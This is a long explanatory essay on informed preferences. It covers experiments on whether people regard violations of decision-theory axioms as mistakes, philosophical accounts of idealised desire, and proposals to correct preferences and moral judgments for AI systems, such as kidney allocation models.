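| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people pick A and D. This breaks Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that are the same for both options. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D, so someone who picks A should also pick C. When Savage realised that his own choices had broken the principle, he changed his answer and said he had corrected an error.

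Allais thought it was reasonable to pick A and D. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has lost a million dollars they could have had for certain, while someone who takes D and draws ticket 1 probably expected to win nothing anyway. People may therefore choose A because they dislike losing what already seems won, which raises the same question as Ana's mug.

Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the disagreement in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed each person an argument against the way they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern.

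A later version of the test used 147 participants and real money. At first, 60 of them broke the principle. After reading the argument for it, 32 of those 60 changed their choices to follow it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number who broke it hardly changed. If only the people who had broken the principle had read an argument, the experiment would have seemed to show that reflection leads people to agree with Savage.

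### Revising choices to fit a rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted to follow, then gave them choices to make. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, considered six rules from decision theory, including transitivity, which says that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Participants could have a rule determine their choice or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 10% accepted those.

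Participants then chose between lotteries that had often led people to break such rules in earlier studies. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had accepted, participants saw the two together and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave both as they were. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

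The average covers rules with very different results. Participants changed their choices in 66% of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence, the rule that Allais's pattern breaks. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence and to fit its opposite equally often, 31% of the time in each case. This gives little reason to think that independence itself persuaded them.

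The follow-up also tested how carefully participants reason. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If changing a choice to fit the rule were a sign of deeper reflection, we would expect the higher scorers to favor it more than the lower scorers did.

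In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule. Participants were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases. These were transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is no longer on offer. The data don't show that people reject the other four rules, because some of the comparisons are very small. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of one rule.

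Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. People therefore seem to regard some violations of this rule as mistakes, but they left most violations uncorrected. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct mistakes more readily when a rule is simple. That would explain the weak results for independence, which involves mixtures of lotteries, but so would a considered rejection of independence, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

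Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used decisions closer to ordinary life. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, then showed them their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the rules tested. An analyst has a reason to prefer the second set of answers, because the students gave them after seeing the conflict. The study doesn't show that the students would make the same choices with their own savings at stake.

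### Why the experiments disagree

Slovic and Tversky gave participants an argument for breaking a rule, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck only explained which option the rule implied. Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked people to reconsider only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it, so their count leaves out anyone who rejected the rule from the start and chose accordingly.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed both features. They removed the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and let everyone reconsider every choice. They also picked lotteries in which breaking a rule could make sense to someone who wanted to avoid regret. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first had a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first has better odds, but one time in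 five it would pay nothing when the second would have paid €30.

Of 237 participants, 40% to 83% accepted each rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant corrected it and ended up accepting the rule, and as intentional if the participant kept the choice and ended up rejecting the rule. Of the 240 violations that met either definition, 70% were intentional.

This method tends to overcount intentional rule-breaking. A participant who rejects a rule, breaks it and then clicks through the last stage without changing anything counts as breaking it on purpose. Only participants who revise a choice can count as mistaken. Some of the 70% may therefore reflect boredom or confusion. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of fatigue in a version of their experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves. Participants in that version left 33% of conflicts unresolved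 at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

Regret may not explain the result either. Herweg and colleagues showed the lotteries to some participants in a grid and described them to others in words. The grid makes it easy to see what each option would have paid on the same draw. Earlier studies had found that regret matters much less when people read a description, but the two groups behaved in much the same way.

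None of this directly tests whether people regard loss aversion as a mistake. The prizes ran from $0 to $30 in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and from €0 to €60 in Herweg and colleagues', so nobody could lose money on a lottery. A more direct test would be to show Ana her two prices for the mug and ask which one she stands by, though her answer might depend on whether she was holding the mug when asked.

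## What makes a preference informed?

Ana might still have two prices for the mug after learning everything about it. Whether either price would then be an informed preference depends on what the term requires besides knowing the facts. Philosophers have mostly approached this as part of the larger question of what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into hedonist theories, which are based on pleasure, objective list theories, which hold that some things benefit people whether or not they want them, and desire theories.

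The simplest desire theory, which Wendell O'Brien calls the unrestricted actual desire theory, counts every desire a person has. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two problem cases for it. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. In the second, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, but would love it. The woman might not benefit from getting what she wants, and the other person might benefit from something he doesn't want. Many philosophers have therefore looked to the desires people would have if they knew more.

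### Four accounts of an informed desire

Henry Sidgwick set out the classic version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). On this account, what is good for someone is what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it, and the strength of the desire measures how good the thing is. The bride would have to grasp how the tenth year of the marriage would feel, not just that it would go badly. Sidgwick went on to argue that pleasure is the only ultimate good.

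In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person vividly and repeatedly pictures the relevant facts. He describes this as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). For example, a woman bitten by a dog at five may still avoid all dogs at forty. Brandt would call her aversion irrational if it would fade once she had brought to mind often enough how rarely dogs bite. He requires less knowledge than Sidgwick does, since he counts only established facts (Murphy 1999).

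Brandt's test is about cause and effect. Nobody tells the woman which desires are worth having, and any desire that persists passes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* objects that the test is too easy to pass. It borrows John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. He knows that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and he makes no error in logic. Rawls accepted that counting grass is the man's good if he really is like this. Anyone who finds that absurd wants a standard for what people desire, which an account based only on information can't supply.

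A vivid picture can also change a desire without correcting anything. Someone who watches footage of car crashes every evening may stop wanting to drive to her sister's house, although she knew the risk beforehand and still estimates it correctly.

The economist John Harsanyi put more weight on the person's reasoning and mood, in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He calls the preferences shown in a person's behaviour *manifest preferences*, which may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. A person's *true preferences* are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi holds that a person's own wants are the only ultimate standard of what is good for him, so a want can be bad for him only if it conflicts with something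 he prefers at a deeper level.

Harsanyi gives no weight to sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up what people in a society want, though he grants that they might be true preferences, which a person would keep with full information. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. The exclusion therefore limits what other people owe the sadist, but doesn't make his preference any less informed.

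In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), Peter Railton imagines an ordinary person, A, and a version of A called A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were about to take A's place.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even though he also knows how little Lonnie feels like drinking them.

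These accounts can disagree about the same person. Suppose a smoker has looked at scans of diseased lungs every day for a month, believes all the statistics and still craves a cigarette each morning. The craving has survived Brandt's treatment, so it counts as a rational desire, though the smoker's other desires may outweigh it. Harsanyi would ask what the smoker prefers when not craving a cigarette, which may be to abstain. Railton's adviser, who knows how strong the craving is, might want the smoker to use a nicotine patch.

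### Why Railton needs an adviser

We should ask what Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's informed self, would want for the uninformed Lonnie, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. Lonnie-Plus already knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, so he would have no use for a doctor's diagnosis. If Lonnie's good were whatever Lonnie-Plus wanted for himself, seeing a doctor would do Lonnie no good, even though it might be what he needs.

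The same difficulty arises with weaknesses other than ignorance. In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Michael Smith describes a man who has lost badly at squash and is so angry that he feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would not be angry and would walk over to shake hands. If the real player did that, he might lose control when he got close. An adviser who took his temper into account would tell him to leave the court.

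Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, which the adviser would take into account, and not because of the adviser's opinion. Lonnie can therefore discover his own good without an adviser. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys some 7-Up because he recognises the sign. He feels better, and after a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, though he may never know why they help. Railton adds that this kind of learning is unreliable, and that people can live a normal life without recognising some of their most basic interests.

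### Could anyone know enough?

Choosing a life takes much more imagination than choosing a drink. According to Rosati (1995), these theories appeal partly because they seem to offer a way to compare lives that have nothing in common. A fully informed person would know what each life is like from the inside and would prefer one, or several equally.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could have this knowledge. In his example, someone choosing between possible first kisses would need to know what each would be like, but after experiencing one, she could no longer experience another as a first kiss. The same problem arises when comparing whole lives. A person who has lived in a city can't learn what village life is like for someone who has never imagined leaving.

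One possible solution is to give her amnesia after each life and restore all her memories at the end. Sobel doubts that a single point of view would emerge from so many incompatible ones. If one did, she might see a return to ordinary human life much as we would see severe brain damage, and might prefer death. Her advice would then reflect how much she would lose by returning, and we could learn little from it about what is good for the person she is advising.

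Defenders can set a weaker requirement. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every true fact. Defenders could also compare only the lives open to someone and accept that some of them can't be ranked. Lonnie-Plus can know about dehydration without having lived as a monk. This reply seems right for choices about drinks and light bulbs, but it gives up much of the aim of comparing very different lives. In 2009, Sobel still regarded informed desire theories as the most plausible accounts of well-being, though he acknowledged that such objections remained.

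Rosati also doubts that the informed self represents the person it advises. According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati argues that these theories identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with those motives. A timid man who admires courage may not want an adviser to take his timidity as given. Beaulieu replies that his admiration is already one of his motives, so the adviser should count it. This reply works if the adviser can weigh the ideal against the timidity, but learning more facts about either may not make that possible.

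Rosati also holds that nothing can be good for a person unless she can care about it. This premise would count against an adviser who had changed so much that the person couldn't care about what the adviser recommended. Sarch (2010) rejects five arguments that Rosati gives for the premise. But without it, a defender of informed desires also loses a reason to base a person's good on her desires.

### When the order of learning matters

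Suppose a woman is deciding whether to enter a convent and has two books to read, a nun's memoir and a history of abuses in religious orders. If she reads the memoir first, she may see the abuses as betrayals of something valuable. If she reads the history first, she may see the memoir as the work of someone who couldn't face the truth. She learns the same facts in either order but ends up with different desires.

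The form of the information can have a similar effect. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman argues that people can represent the same facts vividly in many ways, and may respond differently to each. For example, someone might respond differently to a photograph of the convent's dining room than to a table of its death rates, even if both are accurate.

A defender might count only the desires that the woman would have whichever book she read first. That removes the arbitrariness, but it may leave no answer about the convent. The defender could instead say that an ideal mind takes in everything at once. But such a mind must still notice some facts more than others, and the facts themselves don't determine how much attention each deserves.

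### Experiences that change the person who has them

In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) distinguishes two effects an experience can have. It may teach someone what something is like, such as the taste of the fruit durian, which she couldn't have learned any other way. It may also change what she cares about. Having a child can do both, so a woman who tries to decide whether to have one by imagining her life as a mother can't know how it would feel or which preferences she would then have. Paul suggests that she may have to decide based on whether she wants to find out.

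If most parents who resemble her are glad they had children, she has evidence about how she would feel, even if she can't imagine it. She can also assign probabilities to her future feelings, as people do with other unknowns. These methods help her choose sensibly, but they don't give her the acquaintance that Sidgwick and Brandt require.

We can stipulate that an adviser knows what parenthood is like, but if she learned this by becoming a parent, she may want her earlier self to have the child because she now loves it. An adviser who stayed childless might value her quiet evenings just as strongly. If knowing what parenthood is like means acquiring a parent's preferences, we can't choose between the two advisers by asking which one knows more. Tasting pineapple doesn't raise this problem, because it rarely changes what else a person wants.

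### Preferences that fit a small life

In the fable, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses the story in *Utilitarianism and beyond* to explain *adaptive preferences*, which are desires that shrink to fit what is available. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a theory based on his desires implies that he loses nothing by going without them.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning with the example of a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city but comes to prefer it after moving. If he has learned what city life offers, sending him back to the farm won't by itself restore his old preference, but if he has merely got used to the city, he will get used to the farm again. Under an informed-preference theory, what he learned can count as an improvement, but adaptation doesn't supply a missing fact. Elster also notes a drawback to experimenting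 with both ways of life, which is that moving people back and forth every other year as they grew up would leave them "with more information, but also with less character".

He tentatively tests for adaptation by checking whether a change in someone's options completely reverses their ranking of two alternatives. A fox who gives up on grapes may stop caring how they compare with other fruit, but he shouldn't switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. By contrast, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once he is inside and must be one or the other, he prefers to be a guard.

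Elster accepts that he can't define an autonomous desire. He can list ways in which desires form badly, but he can't say that a desire is the person's own just because it avoids them all. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, that is some evidence that her desire is autonomous, since it isn't just a response to having no alternative.

He argues that adaptation can also make total satisfaction a poor guide to progress. This version of his Industrial Revolution example uses invented scores for how satisfied a whole population would be.

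| | Village life | Factory town | Richer factory town |
|---|---|---|---|
| With village tastes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| With town tastes | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The villagers score 10 for satisfaction. After industrialisation, they live in the factory town with town tastes and score 8, because they now want the richer town they don't have. They would hate to return to the village, where they would now score 4. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must say they should never have left the village. Elster rejects this, because some frustration may be worth accepting if it comes with desires that no longer simply fit what is available. But to argue this, he has to appeal to autonomy, which the scores don't measure.

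Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes real cases of adaptation in India. One is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there earned more and, unlike women, could move up to better work. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. She knew about the difference in pay, so telling her about it would have changed nothing. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams point out that people living under oppression may lack the courage or the experience to desire freedom.

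Defenders of informed preferences can best reply that full information includes more than wages. Jayamma would have to know vividly what it is like to live as an equal, and how her upbringing had shaped her expectations. Many adaptive preferences might not survive that knowledge, but some could, because an adviser who starts with Jayamma's desires may learn all this and still not mind her situation. Nussbaum prefers to judge such lives by a list of central human capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment. She can then condemn Jayamma's situation whatever Jayamma wants, but this also allows other people's judgement to count against Jayamma's own.

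An observer can mistake a sensible bargain for an adapted preference. A woman who never asks for equal pay may want it badly but expect to lose her job if she complains. Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against treating people in such positions as if deprivation had damaged their ability to choose. The woman's acceptance shows what she thinks is possible, and she might answer differently if asked what she would choose without the risk.

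### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch challenges the whole project in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He compares informing our desires to changing a watch's battery. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch will track it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right and a new battery would improve nothing. Enoch thinks that informing desires likewise makes sense if they only track what is good, but then something else makes things good. If desires themselves make things good, it is unclear why our actual ones aren't enough.

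Sobel replies that we can base a desire on more accurate information without assuming any independent facts about what is good. He imagines a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, and they can do all this without knowing which flavour should win. These precautions ensure that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. In the same way, the bride who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and her desire is more truly for the actual marriage if it would survive an accurate picture of it.

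This is a good reason to require accurate knowledge of the option, and it explains why Sidgwick wanted a forecast that included how the outcome would feel. It doesn't support Harsanyi's ban on malice or Elster's objection to adapted desires, since a malicious or resigned person can see the option clearly. Nor can anyone clear away the effects of one possible life before sampling the next. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

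Chris Heathwood takes the other option in Enoch's choice and defends actual desires. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), he argues that getting what one wants can be good in itself but bad overall because of its effects. When Lonnie drinks the milk, he satisfies one desire and then spends hours unable to satisfy a much stronger desire to feel better. His actual desires, added up over time, are enough to explain why drinking the milk was a mistake. The same reasoning covers the person who tries pineapple, who will want the taste while he is eating it, and the unhappy bride, who will have years of frustrated desires.

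Heathwood's approach avoids the impossible adviser, but it has trouble with desires that someone would rather not have. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a drug that never runs out and gives people an overwhelming desire for another dose every morning. It brings little pleasure, but taking it would produce a lifetime of strong, satisfied desires. A defender could reply that the unmet craving each morning counts against the drug, but that may not be enough if the next dose is always within reach. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes an alternative that counts only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. This view would count any desire an addict has not to live an addicted life, but not the desire for each dose.

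Adding up desires over time also doesn't clearly help people who have adapted. Heathwood can say that Jayamma would have been better off in a life where she wanted more and got it. But in the invented figures for the Industrial Revolution, the same kind of sum favours the village.

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a doubt that applies even if we have a reason to idealise. He had been inclined to believe that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value, but he points out that there are many ways to idealise someone, and they give different answers. An idealised version of the woman considering the convent might have reflected alone for a thousand years, lived with nuns, or argued with sceptical friends.

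She could ask her idealised self which procedure to trust, but she would first have to know which procedure produces that self. She could also choose the procedure that suits her present values, but then those values would determine the result. Carlsmith concludes that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can decide how much authority to give the outcomes of different procedures. Beyond that, he thinks, they have to create themselves and can't just discover who they would have become.

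Carlsmith's difficulty would matter much less if all the reasonable procedures gave the same result. They may well do so for Lonnie's milk, since any version of him that understood dehydration would want him to feel better. They are less likely to do so when the choice is whether to enter a convent or have children, because becoming informed can create the preference it was supposed to reveal.

### Five separate conditions

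A preference may meet some of the conditions in these accounts and fail others.

- True beliefs: the preference doesn't depend on a mistake about the facts. The bride's desire fails because she is wrong about the marriage. Sidgwick, Harsanyi and Railton ask for complete or all relevant information, Brandt for established facts, and Williams only for the absence of false belief.
- Sound reasoning: the preference doesn't depend on a mistake in logic or in choosing means to an end. Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton all require this. Harsanyi adds a suitable state of mind, which the squash player lacks.
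- Vivid acquaintance: the person grasps what the option would be like to live with, as well as the facts about it. This is Sidgwick's emotional forecast and the purpose of Brandt's repeated exercises. Someone who has never had a child may be unable to meet it.
- Reflective endorsement: the person wants to have the desire, or would want her actual self to have it, after thinking it over. Railton's adviser applies a version of this test, and an unwilling addict's craving fails it.
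- An acceptable history: the desire didn't form through deprivation, manipulation or a similar process that undermines the person's autonomy. Elster and Nussbaum press this condition, which none of the four main accounts imposes separately. The fox fails it even if he knows everything about grapes.

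## Do corrected preferences count as informed?

A correction can repair a preference in one respect and leave it uninformed in others. The table compares five kinds of correction with four of the five conditions philosophers have proposed. It omits the fifth, an acceptable history, because none of these corrections takes account of how a preference formed.

| Correction | True beliefs | Sound reasoning | Vivid acquaintance | Reflective endorsement |
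|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a false belief with the true one | Yes, on that point | The means now fit the facts | No | No |
| Remove hyperbolic discounting | No | Ends reversals as a reward comes near | No | Only if the person set a limit in advance |
| Undo distorted probabilities and loss aversion | Restores the real odds | Only if the distortion was an error | No | No |
| Give less weight to ratings that look biased | No | Favours answers that a judge finds sound | No | No |
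| Inform people and let them choose again | Yes, on the facts supplied | Not tested | Rarely | Partly |

Without discounting, the walker at the door of the donut shop values the vegetarian cafe at 8 and the donuts at 2. If she has never eaten at the cafe, the 8 is based on her guess about what the meal would be like, and correcting for discounting doesn't improve that guess.

Giving less weight to suspect ratings does even less to inform the people who made them. In the Linda example, if training starts with neither answer favored, the three raters who chose the biased one together have about 5% of the influence, so the trained model mostly follows the fourth rater. Nobody tells the three which rule of probability they broke or asks whether they would now answer differently. They would probably agree with the fourth rater once someone explained the rule. If the question were how to reply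 to a grieving person, perhaps no explanation would change their minds.

### Four people who lack information

Beth sets off for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. Suppose she values noodles at 10 and a meal at the cafe at 6, and is 90% sure that the shop is open, so walking there has an expected value of 9 to her. A program that has inferred both her rewards and her belief can replace the 90% with the true probability, zero, and recommend the cafe. This correction reverses her preference between the two walks but doesn't change how much she values each meal.

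She wanted the walk only as a means to noodles, which she wanted for their own sake. Correcting her belief about the shop changes how she should get noodles. It doesn't change how much she likes them, and it shouldn't, because the shop being closed gives her no reason to like them less.

Sometimes, though, a person wants something for its own sake only because of a belief. A man might buy overpriced bread from an old friend because he wants her bakery to do well. He expects nothing in return, but he would stop caring if he knew that she had started the rumour that got him fired. The methods for false beliefs could easily miss this, because they treat rewards and beliefs separately and hold the rewards fixed when they replace a false belief with a true one. A researcher could assign different rewards to the success of a loyal friend and the success of a disloyal one. But the man has only ever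 acted in the belief that she is loyal, so his purchases provide no evidence of how much he would value a disloyal friend's success. To find out, someone would have to tell him the truth and see what he did.

The smoker who blames cigarettes for a cough caused by damp has a different problem, a false belief that remains after correcting for his craving. That correction showed that he prefers abstaining by 0.69. Suppose this figure is his wish to be rid of the cough, worth 0.99, minus his liking for cigarettes, worth 0.30. If he learned that damp caused the cough, he would prefer smoking by 0.30. If he also learned how badly smoking damages his lungs, and avoiding that damage was worth 1.20 to him, he would prefer abstaining by 0.90.

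If a program corrected for the craving and the mistake about the cough and then stopped, its result would be further from his informed preference than it was after the first correction. Removing one error can make the result worse, as it can when biases partly cancel.

The person who has never tasted pineapple may have no bias to correct. His choices between apples and pears fit his tastes perfectly, but a program can infer little or nothing from them about how much he would like pineapple. It could learn more from people who share his taste in fruit. If nine in ten of them love pineapple, he probably would too. That prediction may be a good forecast of his informed preference, but it doesn't come from correcting his choices, and he still has to taste pineapple to know what it is like.

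Correcting a bias is also unlikely to help Jayamma, who carried bricks for decades at a kiln where only men could move up to better work. A program that assumed the better work was open to her would infer that she didn't want it. If the program allowed for the options she really had, it couldn't tell from her behaviour whether she wanted it. When asked, she might say that she accepts things as they are, and her answer could be sincere, consistent and free of every bias in the program's model. But if she stopped wanting more because it was never available to her, her preference still fails the condition about history.

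### Is it enough to be informed about one decision?

Of the four, only Beth ends up with a preference we could call informed, and only about where to eat tonight, though that may be all she needs. A defender of correction can say that a preference is informed enough for a decision if no available fact that the person considers relevant would change her choice. The standard for informed consent in medicine is also modest. Doctors give a patient the information she needs to understand a treatment and decide on it, but they don't require her to imagine every life she might lead afterwards.

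Perhaps nobody can meet fuller standards for an informed preference. If so, an assistant that waited for one would never act, even on a simple task like buying groceries. Asking people what they prefer is also imperfect, because their answers can depend on the wording of the question. An assistant that knows the noodle shop is closed and that Beth likes the cafe can make a good suggestion without asking about her tastes.

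But informed consent is also a reason not to rely on correction. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) discuss cancer patients who join early trials of new treatments, often with unrealistically high hopes, when the chance of a significant improvement is very low. Suppose a patient weighs the expected benefit against the burden of taking part, and agrees because she thinks the chance is 40% when it is really 5%. Her agreement shows that she values the benefit at more than 2.5 times the burden. At a 5% chance, joining makes sense only if she values it at more than 20 times the burden, so we can't infer from her agreement that she would join if she knew the real chance.

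The patient's choice doesn't show whether her decision depends on the odds, so a program can't use that choice and the true odds to work out what she would decide if she knew them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg allow that some patients might join however low the odds were, while others might change their minds. They treat this as a question for research.

Even a perfect estimate would not amount to consent. Suppose a doctor correctly predicted that the patient would refuse if she knew the odds, and took her off the list without telling her. She would get what she would have chosen, but she would have had no chance to form that preference or decide for herself. A corrected preference is at best an estimate of what someone would want if she were informed. That is enough for choosing Beth's dinner, because a mistake would do her little harm, but not for a decision about medical treatment that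 the patient is able to make.

### Correcting moral judgments about kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to make such estimates for moral judgments and use them as advice. They describe a transplant surgeon who had a few minutes at 3 a.m. to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to review their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose training a model on a surgeon's own judgments in hundreds of test cases, correcting it for ignorance, confusion and partiality, and showing the surgeon the result. If its output differs from the surgeon's judgment, the surgeon has a reason to think again but still makes the decision.

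The proposal draws on *ideal observer theory*, in which we judge an act by how an informed, rational and impartial observer would react to it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat this reaction as evidence of what is right, but don't claim that it makes an act right. They also argue that the corrections apply people's own standards, since most people agree that nobody should base a moral judgment on ignorance, confusion or bias.

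Researchers would first ask people which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They would then construct pairs of patients in which those features conflict, and fit a model to each participant's choices. Participants could also choose to toss a coin, which would help to show which differences they consider significant. The researchers would make three corrections:

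- For ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and measure how much their judgments change.
- For confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and check whether a feature's weight depends on how much else is on the page.
- For partiality, they would hide features such as race, then check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney, because details such as postal codes can bring the bias back.

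Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these ideas. The test for ignorance is the most promising, because participants actually receive the information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that a changed judgment is better, or at least closer to a person's real values, if the new information is relevant and the person sees it as relevant. This condition includes some of the endorsement that most other corrections lack.

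The result would be harder to apply to someone who had not received the information. Suppose that learning more about dialysis led half the participants to raise the weight they give to waiting time by 4 points, and the other half to lower it by 2. The average weight would rise by 1 point, and a program that applied this change to everyone would move half of them in the wrong direction.

The test for confusion has a similar weakness, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge. A feature's weight may change because the person is overwhelmed, or because the other features affect how much it should count. For example, someone might give priority to a patient with five children, but not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

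Correcting for partiality has a different aim. A surgeon who wants to save the patient he likes best may know every relevant fact and make no errors in reasoning, so his preference can be both informed and partial. Removing the favouritism gives a judgment about what he ought to do, perhaps by a standard he accepts, but he may not want to do it.

### What the kidney data show

Sinnott-Armstrong had already helped to collect such judgments for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 100 people which features a kidney policy should consider. The three most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in these features. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem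 won 94.0% of comparisons. A 70-year-old with the same habits and health won 56.1%, and a 30-year-old who had averaged five drinks a day and had skin cancer in remission won 43.5%.

In simulations, the researchers used these judgments only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of transplants. They present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real policy would need doctors, patients and policymakers to take part.

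The choices don't show why participants favoured one patient over another. Some people may prefer the 30-year-old because they expect him to live longer with the kidney. If they learned that both patients would gain the same number of years, they might have no preference. Others may think that young people deserve a chance at a full life, and the same information might not change their preference. Similarly, one person may see heavy drinking as a medical risk and another as a reason for blame. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether age is just a proxy for life expectancy, and suggest varying the two separately to find out.

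Asking people to list the features they care about doesn't settle this either. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, a survey of the British public, most participants who said that having dependents was relevant didn't explain their reasoning. They may have been thinking of the children's welfare. If so, learning who else could care for the children might change their answer.

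People also change their judgments when nobody has told them anything new. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people who chose between imaginary kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was harder.

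Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and considered only the features that were easiest to compare, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why people changed how they decide, even when researchers collect those choices over several sessions.

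The problem was greatest for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. When models were trained on each person's own choices, their error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. A program would therefore be least reliable for some people whose views might still be developing.

Interviews reveal more of people's reasoning. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the public explained how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed their opinions during the discussion. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decisions. Most thought AI might be useful here, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight.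 This fits the advisory role in the surgeon's case.

In *The alignment problem's problem* (Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023), the same two philosophers defend idealised preferences as a target for AI. They argue that Gabriel dismissed these preferences too quickly, and they propose an empirical method for approximating what idealised observers would prefer. If the method worked, it would answer anyone who doubts that we could find out what such observers want.

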